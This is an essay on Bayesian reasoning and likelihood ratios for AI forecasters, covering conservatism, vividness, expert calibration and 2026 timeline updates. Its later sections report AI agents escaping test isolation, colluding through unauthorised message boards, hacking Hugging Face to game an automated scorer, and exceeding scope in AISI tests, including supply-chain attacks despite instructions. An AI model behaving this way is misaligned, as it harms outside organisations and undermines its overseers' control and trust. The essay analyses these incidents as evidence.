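The students gave too much weight to five heads in a row and far too little to 19 heads in 33 spins, which they treated as if they had seen a single head. Across all the samples, strength affected their answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally.

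Sixteen students is a small group, and coin problems are artificial. But in *Decision Under Conflict*, his final report on the same research grant, Tversky (1992) says the pattern also appeared when people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted their own and others' behaviour.

The experiment may also resolve an old disagreement. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues found that people are *conservative*, meaning they revise their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. In 1971 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people, including those with statistical training, draw bold conclusions from small samples. Edwards typically showed people large samples with a moderate pattern, while Tversky and Kahneman studied moderately strong patterns in small samples. Someone who attends to the strength of the pattern and neglects sample size will underreact in Edwards's experiments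 and overreact in Tversky and Kahneman's.

Neglect of how different the hypotheses are can also explain an apparent exception: people underreacted to Shanteau's first two beads, even though they were a tiny, extreme sample. His two boxes differed from each other more than the two biases of the coin did, so each bead was stronger evidence than each spin. People who neglect that difference will miss the beads' extra strength.

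If forecasters make the same mistake about AI, they will overrate one spectacular demonstration and underrate a long series of measurements that are each only slightly surprising.

### Does vividness matter?

There is only poor evidence that vivid, concrete information influences people more than dull, abstract information does, though the idea is plausible and writers often repeat it as if it were established. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made the claim in 1980. They suggested that people pay more attention to vivid information, think about it more and remember it more easily.

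Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found that most experiments had failed to show that vivid information is more persuasive. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, also report that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and sometimes makes them more favourable and sometimes less. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined the later evidence on persuasion in a meta-analysis. The effects of vividness have remained hard to establish after more than thirty years of experiments.

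The effect on memory has better support, and it could distort a forecast even if the forecaster judges every reading correctly. Suppose that ten vivid readings each favour takeoff by 5 to 4 and ten dull ones each favour slow diffusion by 5 to 4 (illustrative figures). Together they leave the odds unchanged. A forecaster who remembers eight of the vivid readings and four of the dull ones will calculate odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour of takeoff. She could avoid this error by working from a written list.

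Experiments on persuasion also have limited relevance, because they usually measure whether a vivid message makes people like a product or agree with a policy. The mistake that matters for a likelihood ratio is thinking a vivid event is more probable under one hypothesis than another, which these experiments don't measure.

### Experts whose forecasts fail

Tetlock studied experts who had spent years defending a view of politics, and so had more reason to care about the answer than students judging coins in an experiment. Before an outcome was known, the experts said how probable it was if their own view was correct and how probable it was if a rival view was correct. The ratio of these two probabilities is a likelihood ratio, so Tetlock could later compare how much the experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' rule required.

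According to *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes and hedgehogs adjusted their confidence less than their own answers required, and hedgehogs fell much further short. Likelihood ratios show how much evidence they ignored. In the earlier example of an expert who should fall from 60% confidence to 30%, the evidence is 3.5 to 1 against his view. A typical fox would react as if it were about 2 to 1, and a typical hedgehog about 1.26 to 1 (one deciban).

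According to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarised Tetlock's book, the experts defended themselves by arguing that they had been wrong only about timing, that the outcome had been a close call, or that they had been unlucky.

Bad luck is the least convincing of these. If an expert said beforehand that an outcome had a 20% probability under his own view, he has already allowed for bad luck. Bayes' rule uses that 20%, so he can't discount the outcome for bad luck again.

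The strength of the timing defence depends on how likely the expert said the event was to occur by the deadline. If the event does not occur by then, that counts substantially against the view of an expert who gave it a 90% chance. It counts much less against the view of an expert who gave it 40%, who may reasonably expect the event later. Tetlock's method handles both cases as long as the experts state their likelihoods for a fixed date.

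Saying that a prediction almost came true can be a good defence, because a near miss may be different evidence from a clear failure. Suppose an expert predicts that a government will fall, and the two views give these illustrative probabilities.

| Outcome | Expert's view | Rival view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government falls | 60% | 20% | 3 for the expert |
| It survives narrowly | 25% | 20% | 1.25 for the expert |
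| It survives comfortably | 15% | 60% | 4 for the rival |

If the questionnaire asks only whether the government will survive, survival has a probability of 40% under the expert's view and 80% under the rival's, so it favours the rival by 2 to 1. But a narrow survival slightly favours the expert, so he would be right to resist that update. "Narrowly" needs a definite meaning before the vote, though, because a motivated expert can find a near miss in almost any history.

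An expert may also realise that the likelihoods he gave were careless, which is sometimes a good reason to update less. Christiano accepted a criticism of this kind after setting the terms of the olympiad wager. But if an expert doubts his numbers only after failures and gives himself full credit for successes, he is protecting his view.

### How AI forecasters moved in 2026

AI forecasters have had plenty of evidence to respond to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that forecast twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The panel used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of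 the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Group | Mean forecast, 2025 | Mean forecast, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages rose, but individual forecasts moved in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. It is hard to think of news from those nine months that would justify such a large drop. Some of these people may have forgotten how they reasoned the first time or interpreted the scale differently, in which case their changes are partly noise.

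Nobody can tell from these figures whether the changes were too small. Tetlock could measure underreaction because his experts had stated how probable the events were under each view. The panel's two impact forecasts record its beliefs before and after the news, but not how probable that news was at each level of impact. A rise of 0.20 would be too small if the news was much more probable at the higher levels, but too large if it was equally probable at all of them.

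The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen by 2050. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The institute compared the 2025 and 2026 forecasts only for AI's impact, so the 2050 date doesn't show whether the experts had moved towards earlier or later dates.

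Forecasts on a shorter-range question hint at conservatism. Participants forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, nearly nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of December came within 18 days. However, the record rises in jumps when METR adds a new model, so one jump is not much evidence that the panel habitually underreacts.

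Some individual forecasters moved faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in about three months Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by August their dates had become only slightly earlier, but they felt somewhat more confident in them. A forecaster whose median barely changes may still have responded to new evidence, because evidence can narrow a forecast without moving its median.

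Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later in 2025, then earlier in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) examines whether other experts did the same. It rounds the forecasts to four dates and uses guesses for some uncertainty ranges, because the experts reported them in different ways. Such data can show whether people changed direction, but not whether they changed their forecasts by the right amount.

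### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people for reasons against their own answer has improved their judgment in several experiments. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one, and their confidence became markedly more realistic. In a second experiment, people chose first, and then some wrote a reason supporting their answer, some wrote a reason contradicting it, and some wrote one of each. Confidence became more realistic only among those who wrote just a contradicting reason.

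The failure of the group that wrote one of each suggests that asking for "arguments on both sides" may not be enough on a form for AI indicators. The form could ask more directly for the best reason to think that the reading was just as probable under the rival scenario.

In one experiment, considering the opposite conclusion also eliminated the dilution effect, while asking people to be unbiased or making them explain their judgements did not. In simulated medical diagnosis, encouraging people to consider the alternative changed the judgements only of those who had been neglecting it.

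Another approach is to ask people how many of their answers they think are right, instead of how confident they are in each one. Tversky and Griffin asked 111 undergraduates to predict 12 events over the next two weeks, such as the results of football games. The students' average confidence was 77%, but only 62% of their predictions were correct. Other researchers had found that this kind of overconfidence shrinks or disappears when people estimate the number of right answers. A person can feel sure of every prediction on a list while knowing from experience that several will fail.

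A forecaster can also express her likelihoods as counts. She can imagine 100 leading laboratories in worlds where progress is steady and ask how many would cut their staff this year, instead of asking how probable a staff cut is. Turing's method also counts cases, and it makes the rival scenario hard to forget because the total includes that scenario's cases. The findings about overconfidence don't show that counting improves likelihood ratios for AI, where nobody has a record of past worlds to count.

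Bets make people commit themselves but are an imperfect measure of belief. During the 1988 American election season, Tversky and Chip Heath ran an experiment with people who knew about football but not politics, or the reverse. Participants could bet on their own predictions or on a lottery with the same chance of winning as they had given their predictions. They preferred betting on their own field to the lottery, and the lottery to betting on the other field. They would have won about 70% of the lottery bets but only 60% of the bets in their own field. An AI researcher's eagerness to bet on an AI indicator may therefore partly reflect how knowledgeable she feels.

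Experience doesn't reliably help either. Goodman-Delahunty and Loftus (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers how likely they were to achieve a minimum goal in a case heading for trial. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Weather forecasters are an exception, and Tversky and Griffin attribute their realistic forecasts of rain to immediate feedback. AI forecasters can get quick feedback on predictions of next month's benchmark scores, but not on predictions of AI's impact on society by 2040.

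## How much do vivid AI incidents discriminate between AI futures?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring its models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards when the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

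Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get the automated scorer to pass their work anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope.

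Experiments have not settled whether vividness itself persuades people, but a vivid AI incident gets far more attention than a table of test results. How much the incident should change a forecast depends on what is being forecast.

### One event and three questions

The attack could be evidence about whether agents of this kind reliably stay within their authorised scope, whether AI progress is heading for an intelligence explosion or ordinary diffusion, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

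Take the reading to be that, during 2026, a leading company confirms that its agents attacked another organisation while under test. Suppose this has a probability of 40% if such agents often stray outside their scope and 1% if they reliably stay within it. The likelihood ratio is then 40. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

The attack's ratios for the two long-run questions depend on how closely each future is tied to straying agents. Suppose a forecaster thinks agents often stray in 80% of futures with an intelligence explosion and in 70% of futures with ordinary diffusion. Averaging over the two kinds of agent gives

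P(attack | explosion) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.322

P(attack | diffusion) = 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.283

and a ratio of only 1.14. Suppose she also thinks agents often stray in 90% of futures with a catastrophe and 70% of those without one. The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.28.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Ratio | Bits | Probability before | Probability after |
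|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents often stray outside their scope | 40% | 1% | 40 | 5.3 | 72% | 99% |
| An intelligence explosion is coming | 32.2% | 28.3% | 1.14 | 0.19 | 20% | 22% |
| AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 | 36.1% | 28.3% | 1.28 | 0.35 | 10% | 12% |

A more shocking attack wouldn't be much more diagnostic. Even if it proved beyond doubt that agents often stray, the ratio for catastrophe would rise only to 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29, because the forecaster also expects agents to stray in most futures without a catastrophe. Someone who thought agents stray in only 30% of those futures would get a ratio of about 2.8 from the same attack. Two people who disagree about what the attack implies for catastrophe may therefore be disagreeing about how often society copes with unreliable agents.

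The calculation assumes that the attack is evidence about the long run only because it shows that agents stray. But the attack also took skill, and skilled agents may be more common if an explosion is near. If straying agents had a 50% chance of managing such an attack on the way to an explosion and a 37% chance under diffusion, the likelihood ratio for an explosion would rise to about 1.5, which is still less than one bit of evidence.

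The ratio of 40 also applies only to agents tested under similar conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim. If it is right, the attack is much weaker evidence about the products that customers use. The attack might have a probability of 45% if those products often stray and 30% if they don't, a ratio of 1.5.

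### What people said the attack showed

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told his staff to "remember this moment as the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). One of the outside investigators wrote in a personal essay that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had known about six months earlier. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company.

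Other experts disputed that the agents had rebelled. "Was this really running amok? No," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the agent had cheated to do what it was asked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Graham and Woodward could both be right. An agent cheating at its task and one rebelling against its makers would both leave their authorised scope, so the break-in alone does little to distinguish them. The agents' reasoning is more informative, and their preoccupation with the scorer is evidence for cheating over rebellion. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but not about whether agents stay in scope.

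The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI companies, called the incident "kind of an upper bound" in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* because the usual guardrails were off. He also noted that the system had not set a goal of its own. He still considered the incident a wake-up call and expected more like it. His view already allowed for such events, so another one shouldn't move him far towards the views he criticises.

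Some commentators blamed OpenAI's security. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) points out that the supposedly isolated agents could all reach a shared component with network access. He calls the incident an operational failure rather than a result about AI capability. The shared component explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that they knew was out of scope. In October the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had merely followed a logical path because nobody had restricted them properly. He rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking", which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning that the investigators quote.

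None of these comments includes both of the likelihoods needed for a ratio. The investigator's phrase "halfway to takeover" describes how severe the incident was compared with earlier ones. But she also said that before she saw the data, she had expected a few agents to break out separately to steal answers, so the coordination seems to have been improbable on her earlier view.

The agents' coordination could still have an ordinary explanation. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which would make the coordination less surprising even if agents have no general tendency to conspire. The investigators could not pursue this because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the cause of the behaviour. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Evidence on that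 would probably distinguish between the catastrophe hypotheses better than any further detail about the attack.

### How many chances were there?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. With so many attempts, even a rare behaviour will probably occur at least once. Suppose there were 30,000 agents, and each had the same small, independent chance of starting an attack on an outside organisation. The chances below are illustrative.

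| Chance per agent | Expected number of attacks | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

Learning that at least one attack happened gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 over a rate of 1 in 10,000. A count would separate the two rates easily, since three attacks would be an ordinary result at the lower rate and practically impossible at the higher one. An anecdote can show that the rate is not zero, but after enough attempts it does little to distinguish one nonzero rate from another.

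The 700 attackers don't count as 700 independent observations, because they read one another's messages. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. That rate is still useful because it suggests how such agents respond when they find others misbehaving. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts, most of which came from a search for agents that had used the board, so the rate may not apply to the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board.

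Disclosure also affects which incidents are known, since misbehaviour that harms nobody outside a company may never become public. The public first learned of the attack because Hugging Face, an outside victim, announced the breach. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

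If the chance of disclosure is the same under both hypotheses, it cancels out of the likelihood ratio for a reported attack, but not out of the ratio for a year without a report. In the earlier example, a year without an attack would favour reliable agents by 0.99 / 0.60, or 1.65 to 1. But if companies disclosed only a quarter of such attacks, a year without a *report* would have a probability of 99.75% if agents are reliable and 90% if they often stray, and the ratio would fall to 1.1. A year without reports therefore gives outsiders little evidence that agents are reliable, unless they know that an attack would have been disclosed.

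Disclosures can also come in clusters. Later in July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. If one publicised incident prompts other companies to search their records, a run of reports may partly reflect better searching. A forecaster who treats each report as a separate sign of worsening behaviour will then overestimate the strength of the evidence.

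### What repeated tests add

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates make the Hugging Face attack look less like a freak event, though most cheating is far less serious.

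AISI also had an incident on 28 July, when agents it was testing took action against real people and organisations on the internet. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports 19 such actions, all from 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nobody can tell from that split which model was more likely to misbehave without knowing how many runs each had.

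AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given them internet access. OpenAI noted that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use that access. The programmer Simon Willison said that, given this set-up, he found attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". If Willison is right, this incident was likely even for agents that would stay in scope when given clear instructions, so it is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested.

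In September, AISI compared models in repeated runs of the same simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

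This comparison is much more informative than one alarming transcript. The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. Assuming those counts and independent runs, the results would be about 100 times as probable under those two rates as under a shared rate of 17 in 96. This is the strongest case for a difference, because it uses rates fitted to the results. Even so, AISI's test could provide strong evidence that the two models behave differently in this simulation.

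The reason they differ is less clear. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model might finish more attacks without being more inclined to start them. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. It considered the main limitation to be that the models might have noticed they were in a simulation.

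After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and it produced the opposite ranking. Without production safeguards, Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's improvements may have worked for the situation that had just caused trouble but not carried over to AISI's. Neither ranking shows which model is more reliable in general. A forecaster who had seen only one of the tests would have become confident that newer models were getting worse or that they were getting better, depending on which test it was.

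### A dull result from a laboratory

The striking Hugging Face attack did little to distinguish between the long-run futures. A trial of AI help for laboratory novices was much less vivid, but its results can distinguish between some views quite well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet.

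Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the main comparison could detect only a very large effect. The researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A rough calculation turns that interval into likelihood ratios. Assume that the evidence about the logarithm of the uplift follows a normal curve centred on ln 1.4, or 0.34. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is

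(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 = 0.32.

No uplift (a factor of 1) is then 1.04 standard deviations from the centre, and a threefold uplift is 2.36. The likelihood ratio is exp[(2.36² − 1.04²) / 2], or about 9 in favour of no uplift.

| Uplift compared with none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 for the uplift |
| 2 times | 1.1 for no uplift |
| 3 times | 9 for no uplift |

Someone who thought these models tripled a novice's chances should therefore have become much less confident. But the trial barely distinguishes no uplift from a 1.5-fold increase, and it can't distinguish no uplift from a doubling at all, so it would be wrong to report it as showing that AI doesn't help.

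The calculation also assumes that the interval reflects only the data, but an interval of this kind partly reflects the model's starting assumptions. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The normal curve is also only an approximation.

Unlike the Hugging Face attack, the trial had forecasts to compare with its results. Experts and superforecasters expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, an uplift ratio of 2.25. Both actual rates were far lower, which mostly shows that the work was harder than the forecasters expected, so the ratio between them is a fairer test of the forecast. For the core tasks, the pooled model gave an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. By the same approximation, this result favours no uplift over the forecast uplift by about 3 to 1.

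*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a more impressive result for tasks done entirely on a computer, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is good evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but weaker evidence that it helps them work in a laboratory. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

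The laboratory result may not hold for newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, and they expect people to get better at using these tools. The 9 to 1 ratio describes the models of mid-2025. A forecaster who applies it to the models of late 2026 is assuming that it still holds, which the trial did not test.

### When a striking event is strong evidence

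A vivid event is highly diagnostic when it was very unlikely under one view but fairly likely under a rival. If its probability was 1% under the first view, its occurrence can favor the rival by up to 100 to 1.

AISI provided an example of this in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

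AISI did not attach a probability to its prediction. Suppose a success in 2026 had a probability of 5% under AISI's view and 40% under a view that expected faster progress in hacking (illustrative figures). A success would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of faster progress. The ratios for the twelve successes can't simply be multiplied together, because all twelve came from one model in one network.

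The conditions also differed from those AISI had planned. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models' safeguards were off, one Windows security feature was disabled, and no human defenders were watching. If the mistake raised the two probabilities to 15% and 60%, the ratio would fall from 8 to 4.

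Even a likelihood ratio of 4 is higher than the Hugging Face attack provides for any long-run question in the earlier example, but it applies to the question of how fast AI is getting better at hacking. Using the result as evidence for an intelligence explosion still requires an estimate of how much more likely rapid progress in hacking would be in the lead-up to an explosion than under ordinary diffusion.
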